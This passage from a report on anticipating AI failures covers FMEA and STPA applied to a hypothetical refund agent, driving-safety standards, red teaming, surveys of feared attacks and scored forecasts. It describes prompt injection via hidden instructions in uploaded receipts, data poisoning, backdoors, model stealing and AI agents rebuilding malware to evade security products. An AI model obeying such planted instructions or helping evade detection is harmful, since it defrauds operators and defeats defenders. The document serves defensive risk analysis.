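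The same caution applies to the remedies. After each failure, the operator adds a check that would have caught it. Anthropic now looks for unexpected characters, and Cloudflare plans to check the files that its own systems write. Such checks should stop an exact repetition and are usually easy to add. Whether they prevent the next failure depends on how closely it resembles the last one. Anthropic's two sets of bugs both involved overlapping changes, partial effects and tests that showed nothing, but they arose in different parts of the system. A test for Thai characters would not have detected any of the later bugs.

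## Structured searches for hazards

Checks that operators add after a failure mainly stop the same failure from recurring. Engineers who build cars, aircraft and medical equipment also search their designs for possible failures before anyone is hurt. They follow a set procedure so that they don't examine only the parts that already worry them. AI developers have begun to borrow these procedures. They also pay people to attack their systems, and increasingly use AI models to look for flaws in software.

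### Scoring each failure mode

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a process step by step and lists the ways each step could fail. It gives each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies them:

severity × occurrence × detectability = risk priority number

A high detectability score means that the failure is hard to notice. The team then deals with the highest numbers first.

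Suppose a shop uses an AI agent that answers customers and can issue refunds. The team might give "the agent refunds an order twice" a severity of 4, an occurrence of 5 and a detectability of 3, which multiply to a risk priority number of 60. A faulty chip that silently corrupts the agent's answers might score 7 for severity and 9 for detectability, but nobody at the shop knows how often it happens. Depending on whether the team guesses an occurrence of 1 or 10, the risk priority number is 63 or 630, which could put the failure near the bottom of the list or at the top.

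*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) acknowledges that the scores are subjective because reliable data are often missing. On its occurrence scale, the lowest score means a failure in fewer than 0.01% of cases and the highest means more than 5%, so a tenfold rise in the score represents at least a 500-fold rise in frequency. The analysis also gives robustness failures an occurrence score of only 3, assuming that nobody deliberately alters the input. An attacker can cause such a failure at will, so deliberate attacks have no natural frequency to score.

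Multiplying the three scores is a problem even when the team knows them all, because the scores are rankings, like places in a race, and the product of rankings has no clear meaning. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares a failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detectability with one scored 8, 3 and 8. Both products are 192, although the second failure's severity of 8 means a major injury. Adding one point of severity raises the first product to 256 but the second only to 216.

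The car industry no longer multiplies the scores. In a handbook, the American industry group AIAG and its German counterpart VDA replaced the risk priority number with tables that give most weight to severity (AIAG, 2019). The tables prevent ties like the one above, but the team still has to supply an occurrence score.

### Whether the scoring matches real failures

Shebl and colleagues compared the failures listed by two FMEA teams with a hospital trust's incident reports from the three years before the analysis. The teams had analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of types the teams had listed, though with so few incidents the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 79%. Seven of the nine missed incidents were doses that patients never received, the most common type of incident in the reports.

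The teams expected most of their listed failures to recur at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Many incidents go unreported, so this difference doesn't show that the teams were wrong. The missed doses are better evidence against the method.

The lists also vary widely in length. *Healthcare Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a review of 163 articles, found between one and 388 failure modes per study, with half of the studies between 17 and 87. Some of this variation reflects the size of the process, but *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports a range of 86 to 409 in radiosurgery alone. A long list may only mean that the team divided failures more finely.

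FMEA takes time that busy teams may not have. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) report receiving 19 proposals for analyses at a Finnish children's hospital and completing eight. Lack of time stopped seven of the others. Each completed analysis took a team of three to six people two to four hours, and together the analyses produced 52 planned remedies. Färlin-Helin and colleagues note that FMEA studies seldom report whether failures became less common afterwards. There is therefore little evidence that the remedies work, although there is plenty that FMEA produces them.

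### Searching for unsafe control actions

Many failures happen even when every component works as designed. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find them. The analyst treats safety as a problem of control and looks for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes STPA as a worst-case method, which means the analyst doesn't have to estimate how often anything happens.

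The analyst first lists the losses to prevent. For the refund agent, these might be money, customers' trust, the shop's trained model and the ability to serve customers. A hazard is a state of the whole system that could, in bad conditions, lead to a loss, such as "the shop can pay a refund it does not owe". A system can remain in such a state for weeks before a loss occurs, which gives people time to notice the hazard.

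The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The agent controls the payment system by sending refund instructions. The agent receives payment confirmations, order records and customers' messages as feedback. The shop's staff control the agent by setting its limits, and their feedback is the agent's log and the daily total of refunds.

The analyst then considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. It may be missing when needed, it may be wrong, it may be badly timed or out of order, or it may stop too soon or continue too long. The refund agent examples below, one for each way, cover a breakdown, a wrong output under attack, a theft and a denial of service.

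| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Loss scenario | Safety requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing | A customer does not get a refund the shop owes | **Denial of service:** a flood of long conversations uses up the agent's daily budget | Reserve part of the budget for customers with an open return |
| Wrong | The agent refunds goods that nobody returned | **Attack:** an uploaded receipt contains hidden instructions | Check the warehouse's record, which customers cannot edit, before paying |
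| Badly timed | The agent sends a second refund before it knows whether the first succeeded | **Breakdown:** the payment provider pays, but its confirmation gets lost | Number each refund and pay each number only once |
| Too long | The agent keeps judging invented cases for one group of accounts | **Theft:** a competitor collects thousands of decisions to train a copy of the model | Judge only cases that match a real order |

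*From Silos to Systems* (2024) divides an unsafe control action into five parts, which helps keep it specific. In the breakdown above, the controller is the agent, the control action is a refund, and the type is "too early". The context is that nobody knows the outcome of the first refund, and the hazard is that the shop pays money it does not owe.

In an article published by USENIX, a computing association, in December 2024, Google engineers describe four places to look for scenarios. For the double refund, each suggests a different fault. First, the agent may wrongly treat a slow reply as a refusal. Second, the confirmation may never arrive. Third, the original instruction may be delayed on its way to the payment system, and a member of staff may pay by hand before it arrives. Fourth, the payment system may carry out one instruction twice. Numbering the refunds prevents the second payment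 in every case but the third, where it works only if staff use the same number.

For an agent with five control actions, an analyst has 20 combinations to consider, and up to 80 when looking for scenarios in all four places. A small team can manage this much work.

The last steps are harder with a language model. In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace which lines of code could send a second refund. Nobody can reliably do the same with a model's billions of learned weights, so it is safer to enforce the requirements outside the model, which is possible for all four in the table.

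### What STPA has found in practice

Google has used STPA on its own software since 2021. According to USENIX, each analysis took weeks of engineering time, and the analyses found hundreds of scenarios before any of them caused an outage. By March 2026, engineers had analysed dozens of critical systems using STPA and a companion method for investigating accidents (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA for Software Workshop*).

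A Google outage in 2021 shows the kind of fault that STPA is good at exposing. A program automatically reduced the computing quota of any service that seemed to need less than it had. It received figures that were far too low for an important service and calculated a much smaller quota. The program held the change for several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody was notified. The quota then fell and the service failed. Engineers had put much more work into the calculation than into its inputs. Since the outage had already happened, this example is only weak evidence that STPA would have found the fault beforehand. Google's hundreds of scenarios are stronger evidence, although nobody knows how many would ever have caused an outage.

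*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault tree analysis. In fault tree analysis, an analyst starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. Three groups of seven students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system to find safety requirements for the software, using a different method each time.

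| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer, so it produced only about 10% more per minute. The comparison covered only three group sessions per method, and the participants had little experience of safety analysis.

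The first column of results, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call recall, cannot measure how much all three methods missed, because the denominator contains only what at least one of them found. The unrounded figures also add up to exactly 1, so either no two methods found the same requirement, which is unlikely, or the total counts shared findings more than once.

The overlap between two teams' lists of flaws can help estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. For example, if one team finds 40 flaws, another independently finds 30, and 10 are on both lists, the second team has found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it has also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 120 in total. The two teams have found 60, so about half remain. This estimate is too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

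STPA also takes skill. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that only about half of those who registered for the first three-day workshop came, and most of them never tried the method on their own systems. Drawing the diagram at the right level of detail was particularly hard to teach. An analyst who leaves customers' receipt uploads out of the diagram won't consider hidden instructions in them. Holthaus presents STPA as a way to discover "unknown unknowns". It does find unknown instances of failure, but it has trouble with a class of failure that enters through a channel missing from the diagram.

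### Known and unknown hazards on the road

ISO's standard for carmakers, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), explicitly addresses unknown hazards. It covers dangers that arise without a fault in the electronics, such as when low sun prevents a camera from detecting a pedestrian. It divides driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
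| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Suppose a test car brakes sharply because its radar mistakes a manhole cover for an obstacle. If nobody had thought of this, the scenario was in area 3, and finding it moves it to area 2. The engineers may then change the software or restrict where the system operates. Once the car handles manhole covers safely, the scenario belongs in area 1. The manufacturer repeats this process until the remaining risk is acceptable. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the explicit treatment of unknown hazards as the standard's original contribution.

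*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that the area sizes represent the number of scenarios rather than the risk. One dangerous situation that arises every day can matter more than a thousand that almost never do. Scenarios can also move back if a software update makes the car mishandle a situation it used to handle well, so engineers have to repeat the old tests.

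For the hazards that nobody has found, the manufacturer needs statistics. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain the standard's example, an emergency braking system that must not brake for no reason. If A is the highest acceptable rate of such events and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous, the car must drive

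−ln(α) / A

without a single one. With α at 5%, this is the rule of three.

Suppose human drivers cause one rear-end collision every 2 million kilometres, and the manufacturer takes that as the limit for false braking. The system must then drive 6 million kilometres without a false braking event to pass the test. But most false braking does not lead to a collision. If only one event in 50 does, the manufacturer can accept 50 times as many events, and the test needs to cover only 120,000 kilometres. If the true figure is one in ten, the test should have covered 600,000. If the system brakes falsely even once, it fails, and the engineers can't make up for it by driving further, because repeated chances would let too many unsafe systems pass.

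Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the amount of test driving, including simulation and testing on difficult routes. All had substantial gaps, and none could fully replace road tests. A car-industry supplier funded the research and would benefit from shorter tests, which makes this conclusion more credible.

Finding scenarios one by one works well only if a limited number of them cause most of the danger. If 1,000 unknown hazards each arise once every million kilometres, together they cause one event every 1,000 kilometres. Repairing each hazard as soon as it appears would remove almost all of the risk after 10 million kilometres of testing. With a million hazards that each arise once every billion kilometres, the total rate is the same, but the same testing and repair would remove only about 1% of the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020)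 warns that when there are many such rare hazards, finding enough of them may cost too much. A Good-Turing estimate from the test log would help to tell the two situations apart.

Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed 159 papers on generating simulated scenarios and concluded that existing techniques do not meet the SOTIF standard's requirements. The most common approach draws on recorded driving, which contains only situations that have already occurred. They also note that the standard provides no way to measure the size of the hazardous areas, so a manufacturer can count the scenarios it has moved out of area 3 but not those that remain.

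For this reason, ISO added a section on monitoring cars after release. Reichenbächer and colleagues argue that some of the necessary data, such as when a driver unexpectedly takes over, can come only from customers' cars. The standard does not cover attacks.

### Attacking a system on purpose

Red teams search for the failures that an attacker could cause. Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, published in January 2025, describes how the company's testers start from what a system can do and where people will use it, then look for the easiest way to cause harm. They found that simple methods often work as well as the gradient-based attacks that researchers favour, and that the weak point may be outside the model, where a test of the model alone would miss it. In one product that processed video, an outdated media component let an attacker make the server send requests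 to internal systems.

Microsoft distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark measures how often a known failure occurs on a fixed set of questions, while a red team can discover harms that no benchmark covers yet. Microsoft automates part of the work because software can try far more variations than a person can, but relies on people to judge unfamiliar harms and to understand specialist subjects or other cultures.

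The evidence on red teaming consists largely of case studies, which show that red teams find real flaws but not what share of the flaws they find. A team that finds no flaws may have tested a safe system or looked in the wrong places. Two teams working independently could use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many flaws they had missed, at roughly twice the cost. Red teams are also less likely to find failures that happen without an attacker. Testers trying to trick the refund agent might well think of hidden instructions, but they have little reason to look for a lost payment confirmation.

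Microsoft concludes that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, and aims instead to make attacks cost more than attackers gain from them. This aim is sensible for fraud, where the gain is limited, but less reassuring against a government that wants a leading model's weights.

### Whether discovery outruns repair

AI models now find large numbers of flaws in ordinary software, including the software that AI services run on. In November 2026 the French technology site Clubic reported that the number of vulnerabilities recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

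The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Since 1.4% of 100,000 is about 1,400, the number of exploited flaws has also more than doubled. Attackers will not exploit some of the flaws recorded this year until later.

Repairing flaws is much slower than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that VulnCheck had counted 217 entries marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That probably understates the repairs, since many reports were recent and some maintainers may fix a flaw without updating the ledger. Still, a maintainer who receives 50 reports a month and can repair 20 will have a backlog of 360 after a year, however good the reports are.

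The backlog of unrepaired flaws matters more now because attackers can use similar models to find the same flaws. Faster discovery reduces risk only when users get the repair before an attacker exploits the flaw. Using AI to write and test repairs would help, but somebody still has to check that each repair does not break anything and install it on every affected machine.

Some repairs take much longer than installing an update. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Replacing an encryption method requires changes at both ends of every connection that uses it. The companies plan to finish switching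 to newer standards themselves in the first half of 2027, even though they knew about the problem before anyone else.

They can at least switch to the newer American standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Cryptographers designed those standards to withstand future quantum computers and did not foresee these weaknesses.

### Measures that need no prediction

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) collects strategies that protect a system regardless of what goes wrong, without requiring estimates of how likely each failure is. They include building the system stronger than necessary, making it fail safely, and dividing it into compartments so that damage cannot spread. All of them have drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong.

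**Fallback** means having another way to do the job. If a shop's refund agent fails, staff can take over, but if the agent handles 1,000 requests a day and staff can handle only 100, the shop will serve only a tenth of its customers. Keeping enough trained people on standby would cancel much of the saving from using an agent. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that a human fallback is often impossible in autonomous systems, because emergency braking has to work faster than a person can react. There may also be no safe state to fall back to. A refund agent can stop, but a car unsure about an obstacle may cause a crash whether or not it brakes.

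**Isolation** limits how far a failure can spread. If the payment system caps automatic refunds at $2,000 a day, the shop can lose no more than that through them in a day, whether the cause is a bug, a hidden instruction or something nobody has thought of. But if customers are owed $5,000 on the busiest day after Christmas, $3,000 of it will have to wait. An attacker can also use up the limit early each morning, leaving no refunds for everyone else. Separate limits for each customer make this harder but not impossible. Isolating hardware is expensive because a graphics card reserved for one customer sits idle whenever that customer has no work for it.

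**Staged release** limits how many people a bad update can reach. If a service with a million requests a day first sends 1% of them to a new version that fails once in 1,000 requests, about ten requests fail on the first day instead of 1,000. If the new version fails once in 100,000 requests, there is a 90% chance that none fail on the first day and the release continues. A failure that gives plausible wrong answers may pass through every stage unnoticed. Staged release also delays updates, including urgent security repairs unless the operator exempts them. Cloudflare's oversized file did so much damage because it was exempt from staged release.

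**Rapid rollback** returns a system to the last version that worked, so engineers can stop a failure before they understand it. It requires a complete old version that still works with the current data and surrounding software. Keeping that version running on spare machines can double the hardware bill during a release, while reloading it only when needed takes longer. Rolling back also restores any security flaws that the update fixed.

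A rollback cannot recover stolen model weights or money that has left the shop's account. An operator can add a delay before irreversible actions, such as holding large refunds for a day. Honest customers then wait a day longer for their money. As Google's outage showed, the delay is useful only if somebody sees what is pending and has the authority to stop it.

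## Surveys, forecasts and how well they did

A hazard search covers only what the analysts can imagine. Surveys and forecasts record what people expected at a given date, so anyone can later compare them with events. The comparison is rough for failures of AI systems because few of the expectations came with a probability or a deadline.

### What 28 organisations feared in 2020

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a developer who built models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. They asked which attack would harm the organisation most, from 11 choices that match the intentional failures in Microsoft's 2019 list.

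| Attack | Organisations that chose it |
| --- | --- |
| Poisoning of training data | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Recovering private features of the training data | 4 |
| Hidden backdoors | 4 |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| The other five | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one. The study also gives two figures for its main result, saying both that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models and that 22 of 25 lacked them. Neither error changes the overall findings much.

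The ranking is weak evidence of danger, because only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of these attacks. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post offensive messages within a day of its launch in 2016. If so, the respondents ranked attacks partly by how well known they were. One of them called attacks on the organisation's models an "unknown unknown". A security analyst at another organisation said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" and that the real problem was targeted phishing and malware. That view has proved fairly accurate, since much of the evidence from 2026 concerns stolen keys and false accounts.

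The sample had no startups and few organisations outside the United States and Europe, and 22 of the 28 organisations worked in fields such as security, health and government. The researchers asked only about attackers, so respondents could not name an outage or a change in the data, and the choices did not include denial of service.

### Attacks that practitioners had met

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems or workflows. But when the survey asked for details, only five described an attack on machine learning. The rest described data breaches, stolen computing power and botnets, or gave too little detail to classify.

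Even the five cases are doubtful. Two concerned image-recognition errors in driverless cars, and the respondents were not sure that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. One concerned job applicants who adjusted their applications to suit a screening system. In the clearest case, which few laboratory studies would have included, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

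The 139 practitioners were not a random sample. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities for machine-learning practitioners, and nine people declined because they knew too little or thought the subject irrelevant to them. If the sample had been random, five cases would put the true share of practitioners who had encountered such an attack between about 1% and 8%. The five cases also exclude any attacks that nobody noticed.

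Before naming any attack, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents what the most pressing security challenge was in their daily work. Respondents mentioned ordinary security problems such as access control 35 times, poisoning seven times and model stealing once. To check whether people were reading carefully, the researchers also included a made-up attack in which altered training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. Any survey that asks people how worried they are about a list of threats will pick up some concern of this kind.

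Other academic surveys are smaller still. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that people with a security background worried more about attacks on machine learning, but its sample was 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023.

### Surveys from 2026

The largest recent survey is by the consultancy PwC, which questioned 3,934 business and technology leaders. Markovic (2026) reports in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* that attacks on AI systems were the cyber threat companies felt least ready for. Poisoning is still near the top of leaders' list of threats, as it was in 2020, and adversarial attacks have risen. The large sample gives precise figures for what executives believe, but executives may still be poorly informed, and a company can feel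 unready while facing very few attacks.

Questions about what organisations do are easier to answer accurately. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals. Their organisations most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had, followed by features built into AI and cloud services, then controls built in-house, and lastly specialised AI-security products. People who volunteer for a survey on AI security probably take it more seriously than their colleagues do, so the average organisation may do less to secure AI.

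General-purpose tools are a sensible first defence against leaked keys and exposed servers. They are less likely to detect an instruction hidden in a document, a technique known as indirect prompt injection, and sources differ somewhat on how much that matters. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cites a statement by Microsoft's security response centre that indirect prompt injection is one of the most common techniques in real incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), published six months later, finds an extensive literature on attacks against AI and agents but relatively few documented incidents. Both could be right, since the technique may be common among a small number of incidents, or Microsoft may see many cases that never become public.

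Experts disagree partly because they read the questions differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants see one another's answers and can revise their own. One expert expected "frequent substantial incidents" in AI security, with catastrophe unlikely but possible. Another objected to the median rating, which put the users of AI as highly vulnerable to security attacks, because the question was about exposure to attacks rather than the harm they cause. A median that combines answers to two different questions is hard to use as a forecast.

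Company filings also record what businesses say they expect. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes Meta's annual report, in which the company warns investors about prompt injection and the compromise of model weights. But companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the warning is probably weak evidence of how likely Meta thinks either event is.

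### Scenarios from 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) came out of a February 2017 workshop at Oxford for specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism. It covers technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. Three of its eight digital security scenarios are about fraud and extortion against people. The table covers the other five, along with the report's warning about robots that share one AI system. The dates in the table mark the earliest public evidence in the records used for earlier sections.

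| Scenario in 2018 | What happened | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws | It did. VulnCheck credits AI with most of the surge in recorded flaws | 2026 |
| AI helps hackers choose targets and evade detection | It did. Anthropic describes agents that rebuilt malware until security products missed it | 2026 |
| A crowd of agents imitates human visitors and overwhelms a service | No confirmed case | – |
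| Attackers poison the data of consumer models | Partly. Respondents to Grosse and colleagues described two cases of poisoning | By 2022 |
| Attackers infer a hidden model's parameters from its answers | In another form. According to US agencies, companies trained new models on the answers | Late 2024 |
| One attack makes many identical robots fail together | Without an attacker. Waymo's cars stopped across San Francisco in a power cut | December 2025 |

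The report was more accurate about how attacks would work than about when they would happen. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that VirusTotal, a public service, checks any file against more than 60 security tools, and that attackers could use AI to produce variants of a malicious program and keep the ones the tools missed. The espionage group in Anthropic's account worked in much the same way. Only the poisoning cases fall within the five years, though some of the others may have begun earlier without anyone publishing them.

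The scenarios are hard to score because Brundage and colleagues attached no probabilities to them and wrote that they were not definitive forecasts. Strict scoring gives two successes out of the six in the table, and generous scoring gives five. If "plausible" meant a 20% chance, we would expect about one success, and if it meant 80%, about five. The outcome is therefore close to what we would expect at either probability.

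Even a forecast with a deadline can't be checked if nobody can observe the outcome. Brundage and colleagues cite a 2017 survey at the Black Hat security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. By February 2018 there was no publicly documented case of such an attack. But an investigator who finds a phishing email usually can't tell whether a person, a simple script or an AI system wrote it, so the forecast could have come true without anyone knowing.

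The most important omission from the eight scenarios is an attack that hides instructions in data. Chatbots that follow written instructions and look up documents were still years away, so foreseeing this attack would have required an unusual guess about how people would build AI systems. Accidents are missing because the report was meant to cover only deliberate harm.

### Forecasts of progress

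The evidence on forecasts of what AI can do is much better, because benchmarks produce clear results on known dates. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

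Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but models had reached 94% by September.

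Todd attributes his errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also tended to extrapolate from low scores as if scores rose in a straight line. After a rise from 2% to 4%, he would expect another two points, although that rise represents about as much progress as a later one from 10% to 20%.

Not all forecasts have underestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast almost exactly right on FrontierMath for the end of 2025 and fairly close on most other tests. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own well-known scenario of very rapid progress and concluded that events had moved at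 about 65% of its pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd's results cover a short period of unusually fast progress, and forecasters who have underestimated progress for 18 months may overcorrect.

These results are about progress, and Todd scored no forecasts of technical failures, so they don't show that failures will also arrive sooner than people expect. The Cybench result suggests that attackers will gain skills early. But more capable models also make fewer mistakes of many kinds, and a failure in use depends on how widely people adopt a system and what they let it do. Forecasters did better on those economic questions. Most expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd finds none.

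The State of AI Report has the nearest thing to a scored record of forecasts that includes technical failures. This annual review ends with about ten predictions for the coming year and grades the previous ones. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 did not. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a prediction that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model. This is a far better forecast than the scenarios of 2018 because it names an event and a deadline. The past success rate of 48% is not a sensible estimate of its chance, because most of the earlier predictions were about products, research and business. The graders would also mark the prediction wrong if a thief took the weights but the owner did not notice or announce the theft.

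### When people first described each failure

Another test is to take failures that matter now and look for who first described them. The next table does this for eight kinds of failure. The dates for hidden instructions come from *Can AI Judge You?* (2026). *Can AI Judge You?* credits Perez and Ribeiro (2022) with the direct form of the attack, in which a user's message overrides the developer's instructions, and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with the indirect form. Each date is the earliest that the named source supports, so older cases may exist. "None found" means that none of the sources in the table describes one.

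| Failure | First described | First experiment | First recorded in use | On Microsoft's 2019 list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial examples | 2004, Biggio and Roli | 2004, Biggio and Roli | By 2005, in spam, Biggio and Roli | Yes |
| Extracting a model's weights through queries | 2016, Tramèr and colleagues | 2016, Tramèr and colleagues | None found | Yes |
| Mass distillation | 2016, for small models, Tramèr and colleagues | 2016, for small models, Tramèr and colleagues | Late 2024, NSA, CISA and FBI | Yes, on a small scale |
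| Energy-latency attacks | 2020, Shumailov and colleagues | 2020, Shumailov and colleagues | None found | No |
| Instructions hidden in data | 2023, *Can AI Judge You?* | 2023, *Can AI Judge You?* | By 2026, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* | Not by name |
| Bit flips in a graphics card's memory | 2025, University of Toronto | 2025, University of Toronto | None found | No |
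| Overlapping bugs in serving software | 2025, Anthropic | None found | August 2025, Anthropic | No |
| One fault that stops several companies' services | 1993, for software in general, Butler and Finelli | None found | November 2025, ThousandEyes | No |

Several of the dates depend on how narrowly the row defines the failure. Rowhammer had worked on other kinds of computer memory before anyone tried it on an Nvidia card, so a row for bit flips in general would start earlier. Serving software has always had bugs, and Anthropic's case was unusual only because three of them overlapped and the overlap caused confusion.

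The two failures at the bottom are the only ones that operators encountered without any experiment having prepared them. Most experiments use a single model, where neither failure can occur. By contrast, the three failures with no recorded use all come from laboratories.

### The trouble with hindsight

Microsoft's 2019 list covers three of the eight failures on a strict reading and could cover five on a looser one. The list, by Siva Kumar and colleagues, includes an attack called reprogramming, in which a crafted query makes a model do a task its creator did not intend. Their example was an image classifier that researchers had made count squares, but the definition also fits many prompt injections well. Their category of testing under unrealistic conditions would include Anthropic's overlapping bugs.

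Nobody used the categories that way at the time, though. In the 2020 interviews, no organisation chose reprogramming as the attack that would harm it most. A category broad enough to include a later failure may still give an engineer no idea what to look for. The 2019 entry on model stealing also gave developers little reason to prepare for attacks on the scale seen later, or for shared pools of accounts and resellers. Its example is a credit-scoring model that researchers copied with 1,150 queries in ten minutes. Anthropic's count for Alibaba is about 130,000 times as large.

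The selection of rows is a more serious problem. The table includes only failures that somebody has described, so it omits any that went unrecorded, were misdiagnosed or still look like ordinary bad luck. Eight rows picked this way can't show what share of failures experts foresee, and a different eight could easily make the experts look much better or much worse.

Looking backwards from known failures also hides false alarms. Someone who listed 1,000 imaginary failures in 2019 would probably have covered most of what has happened since, but the list would have been almost useless to a team with time to prepare for only ten. A fairer test starts with an old list and follows every entry forward, as the table of 2018 scenarios does on a small scale. It would count the predicted failures that didn't happen as well as the failures that nobody listed.

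Even a correct and specific warning helps only if someone acts on it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues set aside availability attacks on deployed models in 2014, and Shumailov and colleagues did not measure one until six years later. People who dismiss a warning may have good reasons. When Grosse and colleagues asked why an attack was irrelevant, the most common answers were that outsiders could not reach the data or that the attack did not fit the way the organisation used its model. Those answers may have been correct at the time, but they can stop being true as soon as the organisation connects the model to the web.

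*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71% of organisations in a survey by ISACA, an association of technology auditors and security professionals, had never held an exercise to practise responding to an AI incident.
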